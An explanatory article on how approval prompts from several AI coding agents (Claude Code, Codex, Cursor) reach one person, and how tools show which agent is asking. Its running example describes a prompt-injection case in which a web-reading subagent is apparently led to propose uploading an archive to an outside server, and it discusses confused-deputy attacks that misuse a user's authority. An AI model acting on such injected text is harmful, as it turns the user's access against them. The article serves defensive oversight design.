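# Knowing which agent is asking: the provenance of approval prompts when several AI agents share one human interface

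## How several agents come to ask one person for approval

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act on a computer. The model itself only produces text, so an ordinary program, which programmers call the harness, carries out the actions. The harness offers the model a set of tools (read a file, edit a file, run a command, search the web), runs whichever tool the model picks, and feeds back the result. The model then chooses again, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's *Glossary* applies the term to a widely used coding product: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

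Some actions, such as deleting files or sending data to another machine, do damage if the model has misjudged them. The harness can therefore pause before such an action and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow it. With a single agent, the source of the prompt is obvious. But many harnesses now let one agent start others, and prompts from all of them can appear in the same window. The person then has to work out which agent made the request before deciding whether to approve it.

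### One agent, one request

Suppose a developer has asked an agent to bring out a new version of a small website, and at some point the model proposes this command:

`scp out.tar.gz files.example.com:/incoming/`

`scp` is a standard program for copying files between machines, so the command would upload the archive `out.tar.gz` to a server. In Claude Code, what happens next goes roughly like this:

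1. The model writes a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool (here the one that runs shell commands) and the input for it (here the line above). Nothing has run yet.
2. The harness compares the call with its permission rules. A permission rule is an entry in a settings file that allows, refuses or asks about a certain kind of call. As Anthropic sets out, deny rules come first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match wins. Scripts that the developer has attached, which Anthropic calls hooks, can refuse the call even before that. The session's permission mode, a general setting for how much the agent may do unasked, settles many of the calls that no rule mentions.
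3. If an ask rule matches, or if nothing so far has settled the matter, the harness suspends the call. It passes the tool's name and input to the code that draws the prompt. For developers who build their own interface, Anthropic lets this wait last indefinitely, and the process can even exit and pick up later from the saved session.
4. The person reads the prompt and answers. The usual choices are to allow the call once, to allow it and remember the answer for matching calls, or to refuse.
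5. The answer goes back to the harness. After a yes, the tool runs and its output joins the agent's conversation history. After a no, the tool does not run, and the model receives the refusal along with any reason the person typed, and may try something else. A bare no to the main agent, without a comment, ends its turn altogether, according to Anthropic.

The rules are binding because the harness enforces them. Instructions to the model affect what it tries to do, but not what the harness allows. The harness also has to track which loop made each call, because the result must go back only to that loop. The software can therefore identify the agent making a request from the first step, whether or not the screen shows it.

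Lecture slides from UT Austin divide a permission system into what an agent can touch and when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate mechanism for each. According to the *Codex* documentation, a sandbox enforced by the operating system limits the agent, typically to the current project's files with the network off, and an approval policy controls when it must stop and ask. A better sandbox means fewer prompts because the agent can act freely inside it.

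In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found what they call runtime approval in 15 of them (71%). Of the five kinds of safeguard they distinguish, only this one pauses the agent until a human decides. Most of the systems that use it ask for approval of single commands or calls. Devin, another coding agent, asks for approval of a whole plan and later of the finished change, and Codex mainly asks when an action would reach outside the sandbox.

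That count covers products that have the feature and does not show how often people see a prompt. Wang and colleagues write that a single task, such as restructuring a program's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code, but they offer this as an illustration and did not measure it. They also cite Anthropic's own figure that sandboxing cut prompts by 84%. Terminal sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans now start in a mode where a second model reviews most actions instead of the person, who is prompted mainly for calls that match an explicit ask rule. People on those plans presumably see far fewer than dozens of prompts per task, at least until they change the mode.

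For each system with runtime approval, Wang and colleagues' survey recorded six properties, including what the person approves, what triggers the prompt and how much information the prompt shows. The six do not include which agent is asking, which matters when there are several agents.

### A second agent, and a third

In Claude Code, the model starts another agent by making a tool call. It calls the tool named Agent and writes a task for the new worker, which is called a subagent, or child. The agent that started it is the parent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a side task such as running a test suite can flood the main conversation with output that nobody needs again. A child can instead do the task in its own conversation history and return a summary.

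A child normally starts without any of the conversation between the person and the parent, though a forked subagent inherits all of it. The child gets its own standing instructions, the task message that the parent's model wrote and, in most cases, the project's instruction files. Children that the main agent starts run in the background by default, so the person can keep talking to the main agent while several of them work.

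Each child runs its own loop through the five steps above, so when one stops for approval, the others carry on. But there is still only one person to ask, so the harness brings the suspended calls to that person. Anthropic shows every permission prompt from a background subagent in the main session. Codex works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that a request can come from another agent thread while the person is looking at the main one. If Codex cannot show a prompt, for instance in an automated run with nobody at the terminal, the action fails and the error goes back to the parent.

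A shared surface is a terminal, panel or chat channel that receives approval requests from several agents. The requester is the running agent whose tool call caused the prompt.

When a lone agent asks to run a command, the conversation just above the prompt usually explains the request, because the model has been writing about what it is doing. If several agents share the interface, a background child agent's prompt can appear in the middle of the person's exchange with a different agent about something else. The text above the prompt then doesn't explain the request, and it may well mislead the person, since it is natural to assume that the agent that was just talking is the one asking.

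An approval prompt may be the person's only contact with a child agent unless they open its transcript. The child reports to its parent, and in Claude Code it also lacks the tool the main agent uses to ask the person multiple-choice questions.

By default, Claude Code allows 20 subagents to run at once and lets them nest three layers below the main conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. An approval prompt may therefore come from an agent that the person never asked for, two or three steps removed from anything the person typed. Codex has lower default limits of six open threads and one layer of subagents, and it starts subagents only when the person explicitly asks for them.

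Child agents also differ in when they ask for approval. If the main session is in the ordinary mode, where the harness prompts for permission, a child's definition can put that child in a different mode. The same command may then trigger a prompt when one child proposes it but not when another does, so the prompts are a poor guide to what the children are doing.

### Children, teammates and separate sessions

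Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* compares four ways to run several agents in Claude Code. One of them is a script that launches many subagents, so for approvals it can be grouped with using subagents directly. That leaves three arrangements, which differ in how much the person can tell from a prompt's surroundings about which agent is asking.

In the simplest arrangement, the one described so far, the child agents run inside one session. The main agent hands out the work and collects the reports, and every approval prompt appears where the person is talking to the main agent.

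A team, as described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, is a looser arrangement in which a lead agent starts teammates, each a full session with its own history. Teammates can take tasks from a shared list and message each other. The person can write to any of them directly, but their permission prompts appear in the lead's session. Anthropic says this can create friction and advises people to approve common operations in advance. It suggests three to five teammates for most work but sets no hard limit.

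Teams in Claude Code are experimental and off by default. Once they are turned on, a team can form without the user requesting or confirming it. The main agent sometimes names a subagent so that it can message that subagent later, and a named subagent generally starts as a teammate. Subagents and teammates also share one panel, so the user may not know which kind is running or which one has just asked for something.

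The third arrangement is a list of separate sessions. The person starts each session by hand, on unrelated tasks, and no agent coordinates them. Anthropic offers a screen for this called agent view, still a research preview, with one row per background session and those that need input near the top. The person can type a quick answer to an ordinary question from the list, but has to open the session to answer a permission prompt. The session then takes over the terminal and shows its full conversation.

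That extra step is inconvenient, but it restores the context missing from the shared interface, because the person answers the prompt inside the conversation it came from. This works only for whole sessions, since subagents and teammates don't get their own rows in agent view. If a listed session has started three child agents, the person who opens it still faces a mixture of requests from different agents within that session.

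### The same command from three agents

The developer with the website now has a main agent and three child agents that it started. `docs-researcher` reads web pages to find out how to supply files to the hosting service, `test-runner` runs the tests, and `deployer` will publish the finished version. While the developer is discussing a page layout with the main agent, a prompt appears for permission to run `scp out.tar.gz files.example.com:/incoming/`.

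If `deployer` is asking, the request fits its job. The developer would check that the archive and server are correct and then probably approve it.

The request is harder to judge when it comes from `test-runner`. The project may collect its test reports on that server, or a test script may contain a line that someone forgot to remove. It would be sensible to open the child's transcript before answering.

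The request makes little sense coming from `docs-researcher`, because its task is to read documentation, which doesn't require an upload. It also reads text written by strangers, and a web page can contain hostile instructions meant to redirect the model (prompt injection). There may be an innocent explanation, such as a model that has strayed from its task, but the reasonable response is still to deny the request and then check what the child agent has been reading.

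A child whose job is to read web pages should not have a shell, and a careful definition would leave it out. OpenAI's sample agent for the same job, `docs_researcher`, runs in a read-only sandbox. But a subagent definition in Claude Code that lists no tools inherits every tool available to subagents, including the shell. If the developer never listed any tools, all three children can propose the upload.

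The command, the archive and the server are identical in the three cases. A mistaken approval is worse than a mistaken refusal because it sends the file. In Claude Code, pressing Esc on a background child's prompt refuses only that call and leaves the child running, so a mistaken refusal wastes a little time.

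## What it means to know who is asking, and why it matters

The developer could judge the `scp` request from the agent's name only because the name was a clue to what job the agent had and roughly what it had been reading. That clue can be unreliable, because one agent may make a request that another agent worded, and the action may use a password that belongs to neither. "Who is asking?" is therefore several questions, and a prompt can show the correct answer to one while leaving the person wrong about the rest.

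### One record for one prompt

Prompt provenance means the facts about where an approval prompt came from. The table lists them as a record with six fields, and fills it in for the case in which `docs-researcher` asks to upload the archive. (The start time and the number of web pages are invented.)

| Field | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The running agent whose tool call caused the prompt | The `docs-researcher` that started at 14:02 |
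| Lineage | The chain of agents from the requester up to the session the person started | The main agent started `docs-researcher`; the developer started the main agent's session |
| Inputs | The instructions and data that may have shaped the call | The child's standing instructions, the project's instruction files, the main agent's task message, four web pages |
| Author of the text | Whoever wrote each part of the words on the screen | The child's model wrote the command; the harness's programmers wrote "Allow this command?" |
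| Renderer | The program that draws the prompt | The harness |
| Authority | The account, key or permission that the action will use | The developer's account on the laptop and login key for `files.example.com` |

A harness can fill in most of this from its own records. It already tracks which agent made each call, and it has their lineage because it starts the agents.

The inputs are harder to identify. Ideally the developer would learn which sentence made the model propose an upload, but nobody can reliably determine that for a language model. The reason, described in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), is that emails, web pages, issue comments and logs, all of which outsiders can write or influence, often go into the same context that produces the next tool call. The safe course is to list every input that could have had an effect. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026),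 in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, do this for files. When an agent writes a new file after reading several others, their tracker gives the new file the ancestry of all of them, whether or not the agent copied anything.

The same rule can be applied to agents. Write $I$ for an agent's inputs and $D$ for whatever has entered its own conversation history. Then

$$I_{\text{child}} = D_{\text{child}} \cup I_{\text{parent}}$$

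with the parent's inputs taken as they stood when it wrote the task message. A child that has never opened a web page still has web pages among its inputs if its parent had read some first. Reports carry inputs in the other direction, from child to parent. The rule misses little, but in a long session nearly every agent ends up with nearly everything on its list, so a usable record would probably keep what an agent read itself apart from what reached it through others.

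Instructions and data also need separate treatment within this field. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires every action to trace back to an instruction from the authenticated user, and separately requires the values in a tool call to come from permitted sources. The upload could pass the first test and fail the second if the developer did ask for the site to go online but the address `files.example.com` came from a stranger's web page.

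Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, draw one graph of who passed authority to whom and another of where content came from and where it can flow. An email inbox belongs in both, because an agent needs authority to open it and then reads whatever strangers have sent. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that information can influence a decision without granting authority. For example, an agent may find the right address for a report in a staff directory, but that does not authorize it to send the report.

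The record is worth keeping after the person has answered. *Guarded Commits* (2026) warns that when approval happens outside the system that runs the workflow, the log may preserve the outcome without the evidence the person reviewed. Nobody can later tell from an entry that reads "approved, 14:31" which agent the developer thought was asking.

### Requester and authority: the confused deputy

The authority behind an action is easy to mistake for the source of the request. The classic account of the difference, *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any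 file there, including the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It was supposed to use its own authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and presumably had none.

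In the running example, `docs-researcher` makes the request, and the server accepts the upload because of the developer's key. The server cannot distinguish this from the developer uploading a file. If text on a web page prompted the request, a stranger with no access to the server has used the developer's access. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. In their worked case, a user asks a main agent to summarise invoices, and a message in the inbox includes a request for payment. The main agent passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user's task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

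*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem more narrowly. With $R$ as the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, a confused deputy occurs when

$$(\text{user}, \text{target}) \notin R \quad\text{but}\quad (\text{agent}, \text{target}) \in R$$

as when an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary and an agent with administrative access supplies it. The `scp` upload does not meet this definition, since the developer is allowed to use the server. The party without permission is the author of the web page, who does not appear in the formula. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, come closer to the upload case. They give a formal account of when a program is free of such attacks and relate it to information-flow integrity, which concerns how untrusted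 input affects what a program does.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and launches a subagent to take the action for it. A record of only the requester and the authority would look normal, because the subagent has the permission. The lineage would show which agent launched it.

The developer at the screen can end up in the compiler's position too, holding the authority while an unseen party supplies the request. If the prompt does not show where the request came from, a developer who approves it lets an unknown party use that authority.

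### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the main agent has started `test-runner` twice, for the old and the new version of the website. The two agents share a name and a definition, but each has its own history, and perhaps only one of them has read a suspicious log file. The requester is the agent whose call is waiting for approval, so the name `test-runner` does not identify it. Harnesses already draw this distinction internally. OpenClaw is an assistant that people can use through chat channels, and its *Sub-agents* documentation describes a separate session for every run, with a unique identifier in the session key. Anthropic likewise creates a new instance each time the model calls a subagent. If Claude Code resumes a finished subagent, though, the subagent keeps its identifier and full history, so it makes sense to count it as the same requester. Names are less dependable than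 identifiers because a newer agent can take over a name, in which case Claude Code blocks messages meant for the earlier agent.

With a grandchild, the lineage matters more. If `deployer` starts a helper to compress the archive and the helper proposes the upload, the helper is the requester. Someone who sees only the name `deployer` will think it made the call, when it only started the helper. Surapani and colleagues also point out that context can be compressed, transformed or lost at each hop. An instruction such as "publish only if the tests pass" is rewritten twice before it reaches the helper, and the condition can be lost either time.

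A fork is a new agent that starts with everything its parent had read up to that point, including any hostile page. Its tool calls stay out of the parent's conversation, so the fork is the requester of anything it proposes. What the parent read can reach an ordinary child only through the task message. A fork could therefore be considerably riskier than an ordinary child, even if both have the same task and start in the same second.

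A parent may also restate a child's request in its own words. If `docs-researcher` reports that the archive belongs on `files.example.com` and the main agent then proposes the upload itself, the main agent is the requester and the child's report is one of its inputs. If the child's own call is waiting for approval and the main agent writes the explanation above it, the child is still the requester. The developer could see the same screen in both cases.

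Agents commonly reword results in this way. OpenClaw instructs the agent that receives a child's result to rewrite it in its normal voice and not to forward the raw internal metadata. This works well for chat messages, but it would be a bad way to present an approval request, since the metadata may be the only trace of where the request began. Rewording can also introduce claims that nobody made. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) traced unsupported statements about approval in agents' handover summaries to their sources. Of 95 such sources under one system prompt, 76 were the agent's own earlier guesses, 17 appeared for the first time in the summary, and 2 were rejections. The experiments used small open models, including Qwen3-8B, so the proportions may be quite different in current products.

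Sometimes the words come from outside the harness. Many agents use outside services, called tool servers, through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool server can put a question to the person in the middle of a call, and the protocol requires the receiving program to make clear which server sent the question. In the July 2026 version, according to the protocol's *Elicitation* page, the server cannot open such a request on its own and can only send its question inside the result of a call. If `deployer` made that call, `deployer` is the requester and the server is the author of the text.

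The Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* ties questions to calls partly so that users understand that a question follows from something they initiated. This reason is less convincing when a background child agent made the call, because the person may not recognise the action. The server's name does not show which agent's work has stopped. In a related Agent Client Protocol proposal, the agent sends questions directly to the program the person is using, but the person still needs to know which agent sent them.

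An agent can also type "Shall I upload the archive to `files.example.com`?" in the chat. No tool call is waiting, so under these definitions there is no requester and no approval prompt. A typed "yes" is added to the agent's history and affects what the model does next, but it creates no permission in the harness. When the agent makes the call, the harness applies its rules and may show an approval prompt. If a rule already allows `scp`, no prompt appears, so the typed question was the only check, and the model could have skipped it.

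### The argument for attribution

An attribution label is the part of a prompt that tells the person who the requester is. The argument for having one goes like this:

1. The risk of an action depends on the requester's task and on what the requester has read.
2. The person should decide by that risk.
3. The text of the action does not reveal it.
4. A label would reveal it, at least in part.

The developer's three possible `scp` requests illustrate the first premise. Anthropic acknowledges that a subagent in its own product may have read files, web pages or command output that the user never reviewed.

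The second premise is a claim about how people ought to decide, though it also fits what many report doing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 63.6% checked unexpected requests more carefully. When several agents are working, "the task" has to mean the task of the agent that is asking. These are self-reports, and the premise does not apply to every request. For example, 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data, so it makes no difference to them which agent asks for it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, argue more generally that the correct permission depends on the user and the context, so one fixed policy will not work for everyone.

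The third premise needs only one example, and the identical `scp` commands are one. Hossain and colleagues give another. A user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The name `docs-researcher` helps someone who remembers what that agent is for, while `agent-3` would be useless. Neither name shows which pages the agent has read. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed said of subagents' activity and instructions that "you can't really perceive that". For such a person, the label is mainly useful for finding the right transcript, and it doesn't help people who never read the transcript.

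### Is an exact display of the action enough?

A critic can accept that agents differ in risk and still object to labeling requests with the agent's name. An upload's effect depends on the file and the server, not on which agent requested it, so the developer's decision should depend only on whether this archive may go to this server. A label might even do harm, since a person who sees `deployer` may relax and miss a wrong letter in the server's address. On this view, the designer should show the exact command and leave the name out.

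Part of this is right. A label cannot replace the exact command, and a trusted agent can propose a terrible one. But the objection assumes that the person can work out the effects from what is on the screen. `out.tar.gz` is only a name. The effect of sending it depends on what some agent put inside, possibly an hour earlier. Even with the exact arguments in view, participants in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 43.3% of unsafe requests. (That study did not test a requester's name, so it counts against relying on the command alone and is not evidence that labels work.)

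Inspecting a request takes time, so a developer facing a hundred prompts has to decide which ones to inspect, and the agent's name can help with that decision. A critic can answer that the developer should open the archive, and the name would add little after a perfect inspection of the contents and destination.

### What a label could save: an invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. A person receives 100 requests. Ninety come from agents that work only on the project's own files, and each of these requests has a 0.1% chance of causing harm if the person approves it. The other ten come from a web-reading agent, and each has a 2% chance. Each harm takes 7,200 seconds (two hours) to repair. A careful check takes 30 seconds and always catches a harmful request.

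*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) also uses time as its measure. Its model calculates when a person should check one agent's multi-step task, weighing the time that checks take against the time needed to find and correct mistakes and redo the work. The question here is which of several agents' requests to check.

| Policy | Time spent checking | Expected repair time | Total |
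|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 s | 648 s + 1,440 s | 2,088 s |
| Check everything | 3,000 s | 0 s | 3,000 s |
| Check only the web-reader | 300 s | 648 s | 948 s |

The 648 seconds are 90 × 0.001 × 7,200, and the 1,440 are 10 × 0.02 × 7,200. A check saves time on average when the chance of harm is above 30 ÷ 7,200, or about 0.42%. The web-reader is above that threshold and the other agents are below it. Without labels, the person knows only the average risk, 0.29%, which is also below the threshold, so the best policy is to approve everything, including the ten web-reader requests that should be checked. The label saves 1,140 seconds, or 11.4 seconds per request, and the benefit would disappear if reading and interpreting it took longer than that.

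The result depends heavily on one group's requests being worth checking and the other's not. If every agent carried the average risk, a label would save nothing. The size of the harm, measured in seconds, matters too. Below 1,500 seconds, even the web-reader's requests are not worth checking, and above 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours), all 100 requests are. A leak of customer data would easily exceed that. In that case the label no longer helps the person choose what to check, though it may still help with the check itself.

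The example also depends on the third premise, because if the web-reader's commands always looked different from the other agents' commands, the person could identify them without a label.

A perfect check is unrealistic, but an imperfect one can still help. If the person missed 43.3% of harmful requests, the rate in Hossain and colleagues' study, checking only the web-reader would come to about 1,572 seconds, still well under 2,088. Those checks are worthwhile as long as they catch more than about 21% of the harm.

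Finally, the labels have to be correct and specific. If half of the web-reader's requests appeared under another agent's name, the total would rise from 948 to 1,518 seconds. If the harness put the parent's name on all 100 requests, the person could no longer separate the two groups, and the total would return to 2,088 seconds.

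## How current tools show which agent is asking

A harness always has the requester's identity, but tools differ in how they show it to the person. A tool can print the requester's name on the prompt, or it can show the prompt only inside the requester's own conversation, so that the person learns who is asking by going there. OpenAI tried both in Codex within a few days in February 2026 and eventually combined them.

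### Claude Code

According to Anthropic, when a background subagent in Claude Code asks for approval, the prompt in the main session shows that subagent's name. If `docs-researcher` proposes the upload, the developer should therefore see `docs-researcher`, not the main agent's name. Taken literally, Anthropic's description also means that when one subagent starts another, the second one's prompt shows its own name but not the name of the subagent that started it.

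The name in an approval prompt usually comes from the file that defines the subagent. A fork has no such file, and when the developer starts one by hand, Claude Code names it after the first words of its task. In a session with teams turned on, the model can also make up a name when it starts a child agent. Anthropic does not say which name the prompt uses if a child agent has both a definition and a name from the model.

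The rest of the provenance record is in the panel below the input line, which shows nested subagents as a tree. Opening a row shows that agent's siblings and direct children, with a path back to `main`, and its transcript shows what it has been reading. The developer can therefore find the agent's lineage and many of its inputs, but only after matching the name on the prompt to a row. Anthropic describes no key that opens the row from the prompt. A subagent can have its own color, which might help with the matching if the prompt used it too, but Anthropic mentions the color only for the task list and the transcript.

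Anthropic promises that approval prompts will name the subagent asking only when that subagent runs in the background. Prompts from foreground subagents, which make the main conversation wait until they finish, are "passed through" to the person. This makes little difference in ordinary use, because subagents started by the main agent run in the background by default.

It could make more difference in a team. Teammates' prompts appear in the lead's session, but Anthropic does not say how a prompt there identifies the teammate. The software certainly has the information. The lead gives every teammate a name, and Claude Code keeps a file with each member's name and agent ID. But a teammate can also start subagents of its own, and in the default display those run in the foreground. A prompt from one of them would reach the lead's session with no documented guarantee of either the child's name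 or the teammate's. (The actual screen may well show both.)

Teams also have a display mode that gives each teammate its own terminal pane. A prompt inside a teammate's pane would hardly need a label, because its position would identify the requester. But Anthropic tells people to approve teammates' requests in the lead's session and makes no exception for this mode, so developers may have to answer every request there even when they can see each teammate's pane.

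### Codex in early 2026

Codex calls each agent's conversation a thread. The user sees one thread at a time and can switch threads with the `/agent` command. Codex therefore needs a way to handle approval requests from threads that are not on the screen.

OpenAI's first response to this problem in 2026 came on 16 January, when a developer added code to detect approval requests from threads that another thread had started and show them in the terminal. The commit message, preserved in a copy of OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)*, describes this as "a temporary solution while the UX is being figured out" and says someone should revert the change afterwards. The message doesn't mention a label for the requesting thread.

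By late February, the harness was following a different rule that set the approval policy of every spawned agent to `Never`, so a child could not ask at all. It is unclear when this rule began, and it may have come after the stopgap. Claude Code has a similar optional mode, `dontAsk`, which automatically refuses any call by a child that would have needed a prompt.

If child agents can't ask for approval, every prompt comes from the main agent. This settles the requester field of the record, but not where the command originated. If the main agent takes up a command that a child could not run, the prompt names the main agent and doesn't show the child's involvement. The rule also stops children from finishing legitimate tasks that need approval.

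OpenAI's *Display pending child-thread approvals in TUI*, a change of 25 February, removed the rule. (TUI stands for text user interface, the full-screen display in the terminal.) From then on, a child inherited its parent's approval policy, so it could ask if its parent could. The change also added a list above the input box, with lines such as "Approval needed in Robie [explorer]", where `Robie` is a nickname and `explorer` is the kind of agent. The list showed up to three threads and replaced any others with an ellipsis, so the person could not tell from the list which other agents were waiting. It covered requests to run commands, requests to change files and questions from tool servers, but not multiple-choice questions from an agent.

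The list showed only that a thread was waiting. The person had to switch to the child's thread to see the request and answer it. As in Claude Code's agent view, this extra step meant they saw the request in context.

Two days later OpenAI removed the need for that step. After OpenAI's *feat: approval for sub-agent in the TUI*, a child's prompt opens over whichever thread the person is viewing, with a line that names the source. For the website example, the top of the prompt would look roughly like this:

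```
Would you like to run the following command?

Thread: Atlas [docs-researcher]

$ scp out.tar.gz files.example.com:/incoming/
```

The choices appear below this, along with a reminder that pressing `o` opens the thread. If the request includes a reason, the reason appears on its own line between the label and the command. The answer goes to the thread that sent the request, whatever is on the screen.

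The code chooses the label as follows:

1. If the asking thread is already on the screen, there is no label.
2. If the harness has a nickname and a kind for the agent, the label combines them, as in `Robie [explorer]`.
3. The main thread appears as `Main [default]`.
4. If the harness has neither a nickname nor a kind for a child, the label is `Agent` with the first eight characters of the thread's identifier.

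Under the first rule, a prompt without a label comes from the agent whose conversation is on the screen, which is not necessarily the main agent. If the developer has opened `test-runner`'s thread and forgotten about it, an unlabelled prompt comes from `test-runner`, while a prompt from the main agent would be labelled `Main [default]`. Labelling every prompt would avoid the ambiguity but take up one more line.

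The label doesn't name the requesting agent's parent. By default, Codex allows only one layer of subagents, so the omission doesn't matter because the parent is always the main agent. If a user raises the limit, a request can come from a subagent that another subagent started, and the label won't identify that parent.

The change also affected what the person could find later. When the person answered a command request from the thread on screen, Codex added a line about the decision to that conversation. The February code skipped this line for labelled requests, so a developer who approved the upload while looking at the main thread and scrolled back an hour later would not find the decision there. The code also passed the answer to a session log, but few people are likely to look in one.

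The February design appears to have lasted, as OpenAI still describes an approval overlay that shows the source thread's label and lets the person press `o` before answering. According to its documentation, subagent activity is visible in the Codex app and the terminal, and visibility in the code editor extension is "coming soon".

The design of 27 February is quicker than the two-day-old one it replaced, because a child no longer sits idle until someone switches threads. But a person can now approve a child's request after looking only at the prompt, whereas the earlier design required them to open the child's conversation first. They now depend on the label to tell them which agent is asking, which they used to learn by switching threads. The commit includes no reason for the change and no data on how people responded to either version, so it's hard to say whether the new design is better.

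### Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, puts the button for approving a subagent's request in three places. Omry's *Sub-agent approval buttons shown in 3 places* describes version 3.7.19 on a Mac, which had an Allow button in a box within the conversation, another on a status line, and a third in a pop-up that opened when the person clicked the status line. The three buttons got out of sync after the person answered a request, and the pop-up sometimes didn't show the command awaiting approval. A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed the bug.

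The missing command is the more serious fault for attribution. Like the `o` key in Codex, roughly, the pop-up is where a person would go for more detail about a request they aren't sure about. Without the command, they may know which subagent is waiting but not what for, which is the opposite of the usual problem. Omry asked for all three places to use one shared record. That seems right, and the record would need to include the requester, the command and whether someone has already answered.

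### What a separate program receives

Many people use an agent through a code editor or another program that the agent's makers did not write. The harness then sends each approval request to that program as a message, and the program displays the prompt. It can show only what the message contains or what it can look up.

OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes the interface that such programs use to work with Codex. A request to run a command always identifies the thread, the turn within it and the particular item that is waiting. The command, the working directory and a reason are optional. There is no display name for the agent, so an editor that wants to show one has to find it elsewhere. But the interface provides enough to reconstruct much more than a name:

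1. The thread identifier in the request picks out the agent that is asking.
2. When one agent starts another, Codex can report the sender's thread, the new thread and the task message. An editor that keeps these reports can follow the chain from the requester up to the session that the person opened.
3. The editor can also read a stored thread's history. Web searches are recorded there as separate items, including the addresses of pages that the agent opened.

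With a little programming, an editor could tell the developer that the request comes from `docs-researcher`, that the main agent started this agent, and that it has opened four web pages. This would cover the requester, the lineage and a good part of the inputs, but the interface doesn't require editors to show any of it. OpenAI advises using the thread and turn identifiers to tie what is on screen to the active conversation. An editor that applied this too strictly could hide a child agent's request while the person was reading the main thread, leaving the child agent waiting.

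Requests for network access are harder to attribute. Codex groups simultaneous requests that have the same destination (the same host, protocol and port), so one prompt may release several waiting calls. OpenAI does not say whether this grouping extends across threads. If it does, and two agents request access to `files.example.com` at the same time, their shared prompt would have only one thread identifier. OpenAI also warns editors not to rely on the command as a meaningful preview for these prompts, so the person has little more than the destination to judge by. A list of the agents waiting to connect would be particularly useful here.

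The Agent Client Protocol is a shared standard for connecting editors to agents, so it can't assume anything about how a particular harness works internally. In version 1, every permission request is about a tool call. *v2 Permission Requests*, a draft by benbrandt dated 2 July 2026, explains that this encourages agents to put the prompt's wording in the tool call's title or content. In version 2, those fields update the call wherever the editor displays it, so text meant only for the prompt could overwrite the description of the action.

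Under the draft, a request would contain a session identifier, a required title for the prompt, a list of choices and a `_meta` field. It could also include a description and a "subject", which is structured information about what the permission is for. It has no dedicated field for the requesting agent, its lineage, its inputs or the authority that the action would use.

The session identifier might help identify the agent, but only if the harness gives each child a separate session. If `docs-researcher`, `test-runner` and `deployer` share one session, their three upload requests arrive with the same identifier. The harness could write the child's name into the title, but the title is free text, so the editor couldn't tell a name the harness inserted from words a model wrote. The harness could perhaps put the name in `_meta` instead, but the draft defines no entry there for an agent's name,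 so each harness and editor would have to agree on one privately.

The draft makes the subject optional because some valid requests have no structured target. This adds to the difficulty of identifying the requester. One of benbrandt's examples is a complete request with the title "Continue with elevated permissions?" and no subject. With a single agent, the conversation above the prompt would probably explain the request. In a session with four agents, the person couldn't tell from the prompt which agent is asking or what the permission is for. The draft allows later versions to add new kinds of subject, but the requester is not what the permission is about. The requester would fit better in a common field next to the title, so that even requests without a subject would include it.

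The Model Context Protocol requires a program to show which server sent a question (an "elicitation" in the protocol). In the July 2026 version, the program can do this without trusting anything the server has written, because the question arrives in the result of a call the program itself sent. An editor that uses the Agent Client Protocol knows which harness it is connected to, but it has to rely on the harness to identify which of several agents made a request.

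The Model Context Protocol's rule covers only the server, so a program can follow it without naming the agent that made the call. Since the change of 27 February, Codex has identified both when a server's question comes from an off-screen thread, with a `Thread:` line for the agent and a separate `Server:` line above the server's message. The person can then see which agent made the request and which server wrote the message, a distinction that a single "from" line would obscure.

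### The record compared

The table compares these tools and protocols with the provenance record. "Not stated" means that the source doesn't specify the point, so the actual screen may show more. The table has no column for the renderer because tools draw their own prompts, and with a protocol the connected program draws them.

| Tool or protocol | Version or date | Requester | Lineage | Inputs | Author of the text | Authority |
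|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, background subagent | Documentation covering v2.1.314 | Name on the prompt | Tree in the panel | In the transcript | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Code, teammate | Documentation covering v2.1.296 | Not stated; prompt is in the lead's session | The lead starts every teammate | In the transcript | Not stated | Not stated |
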